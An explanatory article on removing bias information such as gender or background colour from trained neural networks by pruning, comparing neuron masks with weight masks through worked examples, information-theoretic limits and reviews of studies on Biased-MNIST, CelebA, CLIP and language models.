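# Removing bias information from a trained neural network by pruning: neuron masks and weight masks compared

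## What does it mean to remove bias information by pruning?

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained neural network. Engineers mostly do this to make a network smaller or faster, and hope its behaviour stays the same. Pruning to remove bias information is meant to change the behaviour. For example, a network trained to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces will often also carry information about gender in its internal values, though the task doesn't require it. If particular parts of the network carry that information, deleting them might leave a *subnetwork* that still recognises hair colour but no longer contains information about gender. The remaining weights keep their values, so the original network doesn't need to be retrained.

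A few terms recur throughout. The *target task* is the classification the network exists to perform, and every example has a correct answer y. The *protected attribute*, or bias attribute, is a property with label b on which the network should not rely. It may be a sensitive trait such as gender, or an irrelevant circumstance such as the colour of a background. *Bias information* is anything in the network's internal values from which one could predict b. (Most layers also have additive parameters that go by the name "biases". They have nothing to do with this.)

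### Ten digits on ten colours

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, built a convenient example called Biased-MNIST. They coloured the backgrounds of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave each of the ten digits its own colour. An image gets its digit's colour with probability ρ and one of the other nine colours otherwise. Images that follow the rule are *bias-aligned* and images that break it are *bias-conflicting*, so ρ, the *correlation level*, is the share of aligned images. At ρ = 0.99, a training set of 60,000 images has about 600 conflicting ones. At ρ = 0.1, every colour is equally likely on every digit, so the set is balanced.

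The usual network for this dataset has four convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image. Each filter responds to some local pattern and corresponds to a neuron in a simpler network. These layers form the *encoder*, which turns the image into a vector z, the *bottleneck*. A final layer, the *classifier head*, computes ten scores from z, and the highest score is the prediction. The head's only input is z, so any colour information it uses must come through z.

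A *vanilla model* is such a network trained with no measure against bias. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the average error over the training images. At ρ = 0.99, a rule that maps each colour to its digit classifies 99% of these images correctly. Once the network has learned that rule, only the 600 conflicting images still change its weights in ways that help it recognise digits by shape.

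Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tracked this during training on their own coloured version of MNIST. The error on aligned images fell quickly to almost zero, while the error on conflicting images rose before it fell. When 1% of the training images were conflicting, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on balanced images, compared with 96.4% for one trained without the correlation. When the task was instead to name the colour, the scores were 99.97% with the same correlation and 100% without it. The correlation therefore does harm only when the attribute is easier to learn than the task.

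It is less clear why colour should be the easier of the two. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), networks that could solve a task equally well using any of several cues tended to use colour before orientation. The paper's explanation is that simple cues correspond to far more of the possible weight settings. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), changing the activation function (the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs) was enough to shift a network's preference from one feature to another, so the preference depends at least partly on the network's design.

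An ordinary test set does not reveal any of this. The vanilla model of Bahng and colleagues scored 100% on test images that followed the training set's colour rule, whatever the value of ρ. On balanced images, it scored 89.1% after training at ρ = 0.99 but only 10.4%, about chance level, after training at ρ = 0.999.

### Deleting a neuron and deleting a weight

Take a small layer with three inputs and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights and adds up the results, so the layer is a matrix with one row per neuron:

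$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that the second input signals a red background and the other two signal strokes of the digit. The first neuron ignores colour. The second mixes colour with a stroke. A *neuron mask* keeps or deletes whole rows, and a *weight mask* keeps or deletes single entries. Here is the matrix after a neuron mask has deleted the second row, and after a weight mask has deleted only the 3:

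$$W_{\text{neuron}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_{\text{weight}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For an image with the first stroke, a red background and no second stroke, the input is (1, 1, 0) and the intact layer outputs (2, 4). The neuron mask changes this output to (2, 0), and the weight mask changes it to (2, 1). Both masks remove the information about red, but the weight mask keeps the second neuron's response to the stroke. Real layers rarely have an input that represents only red, so the choice is usually less clear.

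Researchers call neuron masks *structured* pruning and weight masks *unstructured* pruning. Structured pruning also includes removing whole filters, channels and attention heads (larger units in language models). Removing a neuron is the same as deleting every weight in its row, provided that its additive parameter is deleted too, so weight masks can in principle do at least as much as neuron masks. There are also far more possible weight masks. The small matrix above allows 4 neuron masks and 64 weight masks. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) prunes whole filters, which requires learning 240 mask values for a Biased-MNIST network with 531,210 weights. Removing whole filters also makes a network run faster on ordinary hardware, while setting scattered weights to zero doesn't guarantee a speedup.

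A mask can remove whole neurons or individual weights, and either kind can be applied only at the bottleneck or in every layer of the encoder. An experiment that compares neuron masks at the bottleneck with weight masks in every layer changes both the unit removed and the location of the mask, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

*Sparsity* is the share of the network that a mask deletes. De Moura Matos and colleagues report it as a percentage of parameters for their image networks and a percentage of neurons for their language model, so the two figures are not comparable.

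### How many bits of colour the digit gives away

To say how much colour information a network holds, one needs a measure. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the labels b and y it is

$$I(b;y) = \sum_{b,y} p(b,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(b,y)}{p(b)\,p(y)}$$

in bits. It is zero when the two are independent. With ten equally frequent colours, the uncertainty about the colour of an unseen image is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and no variable can reveal more than that.

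At ρ = 0.99 the sum has two kinds of term. Ten digit–colour pairs follow the rule. Each has probability 0.099, where independence would give 0.01, so the ratio is 9.9 and its logarithm 3.31. These pairs make up 99% of the images and contribute 3.27 bits. The ninety pairs that break the rule have a ratio of 0.011, with logarithm −6.49, and they contribute −0.06. The total is 3.21 bits. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, derive the general formula, which for N classes and N colours comes to

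$$I(b;y) = \log_2 N + \rho \log_2 \rho + (1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1-\rho}{N-1}$$

At ρ = 0.1 it gives exactly zero.

So the digit label alone carries 3.21 of the 3.32 bits of colour information. This makes it hard to test whether a network leaks colour. A perfect digit recogniser that ignores colour would encode only the digit in its bottleneck. But a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts b from z, would still score 99% if trained on images with ρ = 0.99, because it would learn which colour goes with which digit. That score looks like almost total leakage, even though the network has no colour information of its own.

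Leakage therefore has to be measured with a probe that is both trained and tested on data where digit and colour are uncorrelated. A probe trained on correlated images may have learned to read the digit instead of the colour, and it would then score badly on balanced images even if z still contained the colour. De Moura Matos and colleagues train their colour probe at ρ = 0.1 for this reason. The test also needs a fresh probe, trained after pruning has finished.

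The same formula gives the number of bits for other values of ρ. The table lists them with the accuracy of three vanilla models on balanced images.

| ρ | Conflicting images in 60,000 | Bits of colour in the digit label | Bahng and colleagues | Nahon and colleagues | De Moura Matos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 3.21 | 89.1% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
| 0.995 | 300 | 3.26 | 72.1% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
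| 0.997 | 180 | 3.28 | 33.4% | 46.0% | 66.1% |
| 0.999 | 60 | 3.31 | 10.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The number of bits hardly changes while the accuracy falls sharply, because few conflicting images remain, and those are the only images on which using shape helps the network. At ρ = 0.997 the accuracies of the three vanilla models differ by more than thirty points, so a pruned network is best compared with the vanilla model from the same paper.

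### Three goals under one name

People who set out to "remove bias" may want any of three things.

Removing bias information can mean three things. The first is accuracy on balanced data, so that the network names the digit correctly on any background. The second is independent predictions, so that on balanced data the prediction carries no information about the bias attribute b. De Moura Matos and colleagues use roughly this criterion. They call a model biased if its predictions share a different amount of information with b than the true labels do on a balanced test set, where the true labels share none. The third and most demanding is that no classifier can recover b from the bottleneck representation z.

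If b cannot be read from the bottleneck z, the predictions must be independent of b, because the head computes them from z. Independent predictions don't guarantee that b is unreadable from z, because the head can ignore colour information that z contains. Neither property guarantees accuracy. A network that answers "3" to every image makes predictions that are independent of b, and its bottleneck can be empty, but its accuracy is about 10%. Perfect accuracy on balanced data would make the predictions independent of b, but z could still contain other information, including colour.

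Experiments show this difference between using an attribute and carrying information about it. Tartaglione (2022), in *Information Removal at the bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on Biased-MNIST at ρ = 0.1, where colour is useless as a shortcut, and a second head could still predict the colour from the bottleneck at better than chance. A network trained on a balanced set of celebrity faces recognised blond hair with 95.3% accuracy, and the second head predicted gender from its bottleneck with 84.3% accuracy.

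The goals can also conflict. Tartaglione then trained networks with a penalty on gender information. The penalty did not reduce accuracy at recognising eyeglasses, but at its strongest it lowered accuracy at recognising heavy makeup from 90.6% to 83.3%, presumably because gender helps with that task.

Papers on "debiasing" usually aim for accuracy on balanced data, while papers on privacy aim for a bottleneck from which b cannot be read. The pruning literature borrows from both. Nahon and colleagues' method, Finding Fantastic Weights (FFW), learns its masks with a bias-reading head taken from the privacy work, and they compare it with other methods on accuracy. Good accuracy in such a paper is evidence that the network relies less on b, but only weak evidence that b has been removed.

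### The other datasets

*CelebA* holds 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The usual task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as b. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) counted 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. Their vanilla network reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in its worst group, where a group is one combination of y and b. Hair colour and gender are much less correlated than y and b in Biased-MNIST. Based on the group sizes listed in *Mind the GAP* (2024), the hair label provides only about 0.08 of the 0.98 bits of information in the gender label, so when a probe predicts gender well from a CelebA network, the hair label can't explain it.

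*Corrupted-CIFAR10* contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and b is the kind of damage done to the image, such as blur or fog. Each object class usually appears with one particular kind of damage, with ρ between 0.95 and 0.995. At ρ = 0.99, Nam and colleagues measured 22.7% accuracy on balanced images for a vanilla model, compared with 80.0% for a network trained without the correlation.

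*Multi-Color MNIST*, from *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022), tests whether a method can handle two protected attributes at once. The left and right halves of the background have separate colours, with ρ = 0.99 on the left and 0.95 on the right. The vanilla model of Nahon and colleagues scored 100% on images where both colours fit the digit and 7.7% where neither did, which is worse than guessing.

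Sagawa and colleagues made *Waterbirds* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Some of the original labels were wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version.

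*CivilComments* consists of comments from online discussion forums, and the task is to recognise toxic ones. In the coarse version that De Moura Matos and colleagues use, b records whether the comment mentions any of eight sensitive attributes, such as being male or female. Performance is usually measured by accuracy in the worst group, where their vanilla language model got 59.6%.

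## Why can masking whole bottleneck neurons fail?

The bottleneck vector z is the obvious place for a neuron mask because it is the head's only input. If the bias information is in a few neurons that the task doesn't need, deleting those neurons removes it, and the head predicts y as before.

Nahon and colleagues think masking whole neurons is unlikely to work after ordinary training. Information about b may be distributed over many entries of z, and the same entries may hold what the head needs to predict y. Every neuron mask would then either leave some bias information in place or reduce accuracy on the task. They expect better results only if training includes an explicit constraint that separates bias features from task features. They don't measure how information about colour or gender is distributed over z, but the problem is easy to reproduce in a network small enough to check by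 hand.

### Two neurons that mix two attributes

Let y and b each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the bottleneck have two neurons:

$$z_1 = y + b, \qquad z_2 = y - b$$

With both neurons in place, half their sum is y and half their difference is b, so z reveals both attributes completely. If the mask keeps only z₁, the remaining value is 2 when both attributes are +1, −2 when both are −1, and 0 when they differ. It is 0 half of the time, and y is then equally likely to be +1 or −1. So z₁ gives half a bit of information about y, and the best possible classifier is right 75% of the time. The same is true of b. Keeping only z₂ has the same result, except that z₂ is 0 when the attributes agree.

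| Neurons kept | Information about y | Information about b | Best accuracy on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| z₁ | 0.5 bit | 0.5 bit | 75% |
| z₂ | 0.5 bit | 0.5 bit | 75% |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 50% |

No neuron mask gives more information about y than about b. But y and b are perfectly separable, because z₁ + z₂ = 2y, which contains all the information about y and none about b. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a general limit. A new representation that carries no information about b can keep at most H(z|b) bits of information about z, where H(z|b) is the uncertainty about z that remains once b is known. In this example the limit is one bit. The sum z₁ + z₂ keeps that full bit, while the only neuron mask that removes b completely keeps no information.

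The table assumes the best possible head for each mask, but pruning usually leaves the head unchanged, which can give a worse result. Suppose the head computes z₁ − 0.5z₂ and predicts the sign. This equals 0.5y + 1.5b, so the prediction always matches b and is right about y half of the time. If a coin toss decides the prediction when the output is 0, deleting z₂ raises the accuracy to 75%. Deleting z₁ leaves −0.5y + 0.5b, which has the wrong sign whenever it isn't zero, so the accuracy falls to 25%.

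### Why ordinary training allows the mixing

The training loss depends on z only through the head's scores. Suppose one network has bottleneck (y, b) and head weights (1, 0), and another has bottleneck ((y + b)/√2, (y − b)/√2) and head weights (1/√2, 1/√2). Both heads output y for every input, so the two networks have the same loss. A neuron mask can remove b from the first network but not from the second, where both neurons mix b with y. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, doesn't favour either network, because turning the axes of the bottleneck leaves that sum unchanged.

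A similar symmetry appears in unsupervised learning, where a model has to find the separate factors behind its data without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) proves that this is impossible in general without assumptions about both the model and the data. A vanilla classifier is trained with labels for y but none for b.

The comparison above ignores activation functions. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero in each neuron separately, so rotating the axes changes what the network computes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) found that in every model tested, representations tended to align with the directions along which the activation function acts. In one experiment, a network with 24 neurons applied its activation function along 48 other directions. After training, the representations aligned with those directions instead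 of with the neurons. So single neurons have a special status in standard networks, including the Biased-MNIST network, which has a ReLU after every convolutional layer.

This weakens the pessimistic argument but doesn't refute it. Even when a representation aligns with individual neurons, one of them may respond to red sevens and so carry both colour and digit. *NeuronTune* (2025), which uses a model's prediction outcomes to flag "biased" dimensions of the bottleneck, warns that a flagged dimension need not represent only the spurious attribute. Its example is a dimension that represents the colour blue, which counts as biased when the class is "rectangle" and as unbiased when the class is "blue". Whether a neuron can be removed without harming the task therefore depends on the task as well as the neuron.

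Some training methods do explicitly constrain where a network stores information. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) lets the user choose which training examples can update which parameters, so that a capability ends up in a chosen region that the user can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops this method for language models. Examples of the unwanted knowledge don't update the parameters to be kept, which confines most of that knowledge to a designated part of the network. That part is switched off on all other examples, so the model learns to work without it. After training, the parameters in the designated part are set to zero.

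After these two steps, the unwanted information is in one part of the network that the task doesn't depend on, which is what a bottleneck mask needs. But both methods must be applied during training, so they can't help with a network that is already trained. They also sort training examples into those to forget and those to retain, and there is no obvious way to sort the images in Biased-MNIST because every one has a background colour.

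### What changes when the mask can delete weights

Return to the two mixed neurons, and suppose that they receive y and b as separate inputs. The layer is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} y \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

Deleting the two weights in the right-hand column leaves z₁ = z₂ = y, so the bottleneck keeps all the information about y and none about b. Even the badly biased head from before now works, since z₁ − 0.5z₂ equals 0.5y.

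A neuron mask can also work in this example if it reaches one layer further back. The two deleted weights are the only ones leaving the input for b, so if y and b are the outputs of two hidden neurons in an earlier layer, deleting the hidden neuron for b has exactly the same effect. The original neuron mask failed because it was confined to the bottleneck, so the example doesn't show that weight masks succeed where neuron masks fail. Nahon and colleagues go directly from masking bottleneck neurons to masking weights throughout the encoder, which changes both the type of mask and the layers it covers.

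For a case where only a weight mask works, a neuron has to be useful in one place and harmful in another. Suppose a task has four classes, given by two independent shape features p and q, each ±1. Three hidden neurons compute h₁ = p + b, h₂ = b and h₃ = q, and the bottleneck is

$$z_1 = h_1 - h_2 = p, \qquad z_2 = h_3 + h_2 = q + b$$

Here h₂ cancels the bias information in z₁ and adds it to z₂. Deleting h₂ removes the bias information from z₂ but leaves z₁ = p + b. Deleting any other neuron loses p or q, so no neuron mask in either layer can remove the bias information and keep both p and q. Deleting only the weight from h₂ to z₂ does this, and the bottleneck becomes (p, q).

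Weight masks have limits as well. Suppose that the inputs to the bottleneck layer are already mixed, u₁ = y + b and u₂ = y − b, and that the weights are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then z₁ = 1.5y + 0.5b and z₂ = 1.5y − 0.5b. Of the sixteen possible weight masks for this layer, nine leave both attributes fully readable, six leave half a bit of information about each, and the one that deletes every weight leaves none. No mask yields y free of b, although z₁ + z₂ = 3y. Changing both weights of 0.5 to 1 would solve the problem, because each neuron would then output 2y, but masking can only set weights to zero. A mask would have to act in an earlier layer, before y and b were mixed.

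In this last network, the sign of z₁ always equals y, so a head that uses only z₁ is 100% accurate and its predictions are independent of b, without any pruning. But no mask of this layer can make b unreadable from z while keeping y readable.

### Every neuron mask is also a weight mask

That deleting a neuron amounts to deleting its row of weights and its additive parameter can be written in one line. Let a layer compute σ(Wx + a), with weights W, additive parameters a and activation function σ. Let the neuron mask m have one entry of 0 or 1 per neuron, and let the weight mask B repeat mᵢ along row i. Writing ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication,

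$$(B \odot W)x + m \odot a = m \odot (Wx + a)$$

Surviving neurons receive the same value as before and deleted ones receive zero. A ReLU turns zero into zero, so the two masked layers have identical outputs. (If an activation function doesn't map zero to zero, deleting the weights that leave the neuron achieves the same.)

All neuron masks are therefore among the weight masks for the same layers. If J is any training objective that depends only on what the masked network computes, then

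$$\min_{\text{weight masks}} J \;\le\; \min_{\text{neuron masks}} J$$

The best weight mask is at least as good as the best neuron mask, but only if both kinds may act on the same layers. For example, weight masks on the bottleneck layer alone don't include all neuron masks on the whole encoder.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gap between weight masking and neuron masking can be very large in networks with random, untrained weights. Masking weights in a sufficiently wide random network can approximate any ReLU network that has bounded weights and half the depth. Deleting neurons from a random two-layer network is only about as powerful as training its output layer alone, which can require exponentially many neurons or exponentially large weights to imitate one ReLU neuron. Training gives neurons useful functions, so the gap may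 be much smaller in a trained network. For instance, FFW's neuron masks and weight masks scored within about three points of each other.

The inequality applies to the best mask that exists, which a search may not find. Malach and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best weight mask for every data distribution. In practice, researchers learn masks by gradient descent, which can get stuck. A search over neuron masks covers far fewer possibilities, so it could find a better mask than a search over weight masks does.

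A low value of J also does not guarantee good behaviour on new data. When there are more masks to choose from, it is easier to fit accidental patterns in the training set. The network that De Moura Matos and colleagues prune for CelebA has 11,177,538 weights, and their neuron mask has 3,840 values. The few blond men in the training set are the only examples from which either kind of mask could learn that men can be blond.

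The danger is greater if the mask is learned on biased data. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, analyse a linear classifier with one core feature that always equals y and D spurious features. Each spurious feature equals y with probability p > 0.5 during training and with probability 0.5 in the test. A random weight mask keeps the core weight with probability π₀ and spurious weight i with probability πᵢ. If αᵢ is the ratio of that spurious weight to the core weight, the training error is at most

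$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2\left(\pi_0 + (2p-1)\sum_i \alpha_i \pi_i\right)^2}{4\sum_i \alpha_i^2 + 1}\right)$$

The bound for the test error has the same form but lacks the sum in the numerator. Keeping spurious weights therefore lowers the training bound but not the test bound, so training a mask on such data favors keeping them.

Upper bounds are indirect evidence, and this one is loose. A mask that keeps only the core weight makes no errors, yet its test bound is never below 0.27. Counting errors directly gives clearer evidence. With a core weight of 1, three spurious weights of 0.5 and p = 0.95, the unpruned classifier is wrong only when all three spurious features disagree with y. That happens in 12.5% of balanced examples but in only 0.0125% of training examples, or seven or eight out of 60,000. Deleting the spurious weights would correct all of these mistakes but barely lower the training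 error.

De Moura Matos and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they ran FFW on biased data (ρ = 0.99) instead of the balanced data it normally uses to learn its masks. The pruned network scored 80.6% on balanced images, worse than the vanilla model's 88.9%.

### When the task needs the attribute

Pruning can also fail when the mask is fine enough and reaches every layer, because the task may depend on b. Suppose that digits appear equally often in white on black and in black on white, and that the task is to decide whether a particular pixel is ink. A bright pixel is ink on a black background and paper on a white one, so its brightness alone gives no information about the answer. The network also needs the background colour, even though that colour is statistically independent of whether the pixel is ink. Deleting the background information in an early layer would therefore reduce accuracy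 to chance, but the network could do without it at the bottleneck if it had already computed the answer.

Nahon and colleagues describe the dependence on b with two numbers between 0 and 1. The *model biasedness* φ is the tendency of the model to rely on the bias attribute. The *task biasedness* K_bia is the extent to which solving the task requires that attribute. The error caused by giving it up is

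$$\varepsilon_{\text{bia}} = K_{\text{bia}}(1-\phi)$$

If K_bia is 0.8, a model that stops relying on b altogether has an error of 0.8 from this cause, and one that halves its reliance on b has an error of 0.4. If K_bia is 0.1, the error from giving up b completely is only 0.1.

They also derive how much information the predictions ŷ share with b. With N classes, N values of b and no error from missing bias features, the share of predictions that match the attribute is q = ρ + φ(1 − ρ). All bias-aligned examples match, along with a fraction φ of the conflicting ones. The shared information follows from the earlier formula for I(b;y), with q in place of ρ. As a fraction of the maximum, log₂ N, it is

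$$\frac{I(b;\hat y)}{\log_2 N} = 1 + \frac{q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{N-1}}{\log_2 N}$$

This is the corrected version from the paper's appendix, since the equation in the main text contains typos. For ten classes it gives:

| Model biasedness φ | Data with ρ = 0.9 | Balanced data, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.76 in the first row comes entirely from the correct answers, so the balanced column shows much more clearly how much a model relies on b.

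Nahon and colleagues examine performance by plotting the information that predictions share with the correct labels, for ten classes at ρ = 0.9. As φ approaches zero, this shared information rises when K_bia is low, so removing bias information helps, but it falls when K_bia is high. They conclude that debiasing sometimes means balancing features rather than removing the attribute entirely.

The direction of these effects is plausible, but the exact curves are not very reliable. The model assumes that each class has one associated value of b, that errors are uniform across classes and that every error is due to the bias. The joint probabilities behind the performance formula should also add up to 1, but they do so only when φ and K_bia are both 0 or both 1. For example, they add up to 0.9 when φ = 0, K_bia = 1 and ρ = 0.9. This doesn't affect the table, because q and 1 − q always add up to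 1. The paper also doesn't estimate K_bia for any dataset.

A stricter result is available for the case where y and b each have two values and the input determines both. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, prove that a representation with no information about b can contain at most

$$H(y) - \Delta \cdot H(b)$$

bits about y. H is the uncertainty in bits, and Δ is the difference between the probability that y = 1 when b = 0 and the probability that y = 1 when b = 1. If y and b are independent, Δ is 0 and the representation can keep everything about y. If they always coincide, it can keep nothing. Unlike K_bia, Δ can be estimated by counting examples.

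Suppose that both labels are balanced and agree with probability ρ. Then Δ = 2ρ − 1 and the limit is 2 − 2ρ bits. At ρ = 0.99, a representation that carries no information about b on the training distribution can keep at most 0.02 of the 1 bit about y. This limit applies to every method, including the best possible weight mask, however well the shapes in the images identify the class. On balanced data, where ρ = 0.5, the limit is the full bit. Removing all information about b, as measured on strongly correlated data, therefore removes nearly all information about y, even when the task doesn't need b.

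Removal can do harm even when the data are balanced. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies linear models with fewer training examples than features. In one example, the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the spurious feature is s = x₁ + αx₂. The only training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so it gives no information about the role of x₂. When fitted with the smallest possible weights, the model learns 2x₁ without s and x₁ + s with it. Theம model with s therefore predicts 2x₁ + αx₂, which is exactly right if α = 2 but worse than the model without s if α = −2.

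The core features determine the answer here, so the spurious feature adds no information. It can still help by guiding the model towards a good solution where the data don't fully determine the weights. Khani and Liang prove that it can help even when it is independent of y in both training and test data. Their result doesn't apply directly to masks, because they refit their models after removing the feature, whereas a pruned network keeps its remaining weights.

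## How widely is an attribute spread over neurons, and can a projection remove it?

Masking bottleneck neurons is most likely to work if only a few of them carry information about b. The most detailed measurements of how widely an attribute is spread over neurons come from language models and mostly concern grammatical attributes such as tense and number.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, counted how many neurons it takes to predict such attributes from two kinds of word vector. FastText gives each word a fixed vector, while BERT, a language model, computes a vector of 768 neurons that depends on the sentence. Picking 50 of BERT's neurons one at a time would require about 38,000 probes per attribute if each candidate set needed a new one. They instead fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the vectors for each value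 of the attribute, such as past or present tense. The distribution for any subset of neurons follows from the fitted means and covariances, so a single fit provides a probe for every subset. They then repeatedly added the neuron that most improved the probe's log-likelihood on held-out words.

Across 36 languages, about 35 neurons in BERT and 10 in fastText were enough for most attributes. The best two fastText neurons supplied at least 31% of the information needed to determine the attribute, about twice as much as BERT's best two. With 50 neurons, the gap was five percentage points, and accuracy was about as high as with the full vector. The number of neurons also varies with the property. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), information about verbs was spread over many neurons and information about interjections over a few.

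These numbers look encouraging for neuron masks, but they answer a different question. The experiments looked for a small set of neurons that is enough to read the attribute, whereas a mask has to delete every such set. Suppose that b is +1 or −1 and that each of 768 neurons computes

$$z_i = b + n_i$$

where the nᵢ are independent normal noise with standard deviation 2.5. The best accuracy from k neurons is Φ(√k/2.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 65.5% for one neuron, 89.7% for ten and 99.1% for 35. The curve flattens early even though all 768 neurons are equally informative. After deleting 35 of them, one can read b from any other 35 just as well. To get the accuracy below 70%, a mask would have to delete 767.

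Comparing the best-ranked neurons with randomly chosen ones can help show whether an attribute is spread redundantly over many neurons or concentrated in a few. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, made this comparison for 13 grammatical attributes in nine languages, using a multilingual BERT. For a given probe, the best-ranked neurons usually gave higher accuracy than random ones, and random ones did better than the worst-ranked, so neurons are not all equally informative. But in about half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one type of probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than another type did with its own best ranking. The number of neurons found to carry an attribute therefore depends partly on the probe.

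### Gender, age and race

For demographic attributes, most of the evidence comes from deleting units and measuring how a model's output changes. Many of these studies use CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same vector space. In *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2021) estimated the mutual information between gender and each of the 500 dimensions they report for CLIP's vectors, and deleted the 100 dimensions with the highest values, which amounts to applying a bottleneck neuron mask. Image searches for queries such as "a person is cooking" then returned a more even mix of men and women.

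Later papers that used the method deleted more dimensions. *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (2023) settled on 312 as a compromise between bias and retrieval performance. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023), deleting more dimensions made the method more effective, but the reduced vectors did worse on several tasks unrelated to gender. We would expect this if gender were spread over many dimensions that other tasks also need. The ranking may also have contributed to the worse results, because it scores each dimension alone and so ignores redundancy.

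There is similar evidence from other kinds of images. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compared the average image vectors of different patient groups and found small differences spread across the dimensions, whereas the difference between image and text vectors was concentrated in a few. For face recognition, *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, Multi-IVE, in which deleting coordinates of the face vector in random order removed as much attribute information as deleting the most predictive coordinates first.

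Other studies have found more concentrated attributes. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) identified four attention heads in CLIP's last layers whose deletion reduced gender bias in recognising professions and slightly improved accuracy. Deleting random heads from the same layers had no such effect. But the bias, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.381 to 0.362, so about 95% of it remained. Deleting the candidate heads for age had weaker and less consistent effects.

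*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) reports small sets of gender neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Most were in early layers, though on one dataset Llama had very few, mainly in its first layer and last few layers. Other methods of ranking neurons picked ones in later layers, and masking those worked less well. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) distinguishes "gender neurons", which respond to words such as "nurse" and "guard", from "general neurons", which contribute to gender bias but also support common tasks, so deleting them to remove bias would damage other abilities.

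Superposition is one explanation for such shared neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer neurons and then reconstruct it. The networks could store more features than they had neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), directions must overlap when a network represents more features than it has neurons, because they cannot all be at right angles.

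For example, two neurons can hold three features along directions 120° apart:

$$(1, 0), \quad \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If the second feature is the protected attribute, a neuron mask can remove it only by deleting both neurons. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks but are much less sure that the geometry in their toy models does. They also note that a layer often contains some neurons with a single clear meaning and others with several.

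### Predicting the attribute and using it

A neuron that predicts b perfectly may still have no effect on the model's answer, because the head can leave it unused. A ranking by predictive power would put such a neuron first, even though deleting it would not change the answer.

Antverg and Belinkov tested this further inside the network. They could zero out about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the model's output. They then shifted neurons from their average for one value of the attribute towards their average for the other, by up to eight times the difference between the two. For grammatical gender in Spanish, shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 made 49% of the predicted words wrong, and in 37% of cases the model predicted the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing out 50 neurons from the same ranking made only 1% of the predicted words wrong,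 and none of these errors was the right word in the wrong gender.

So the model did use these neurons, although deleting them had almost no effect. A plausible reason is that setting a neuron to zero only removes evidence about gender, which other neurons can still provide, while a large shift adds evidence for the wrong gender. The ranking behind this result sorted neurons by the difference between their averages. It was usually worse than the other rankings at finding neurons for a probe, but better at finding neurons that affect the output.

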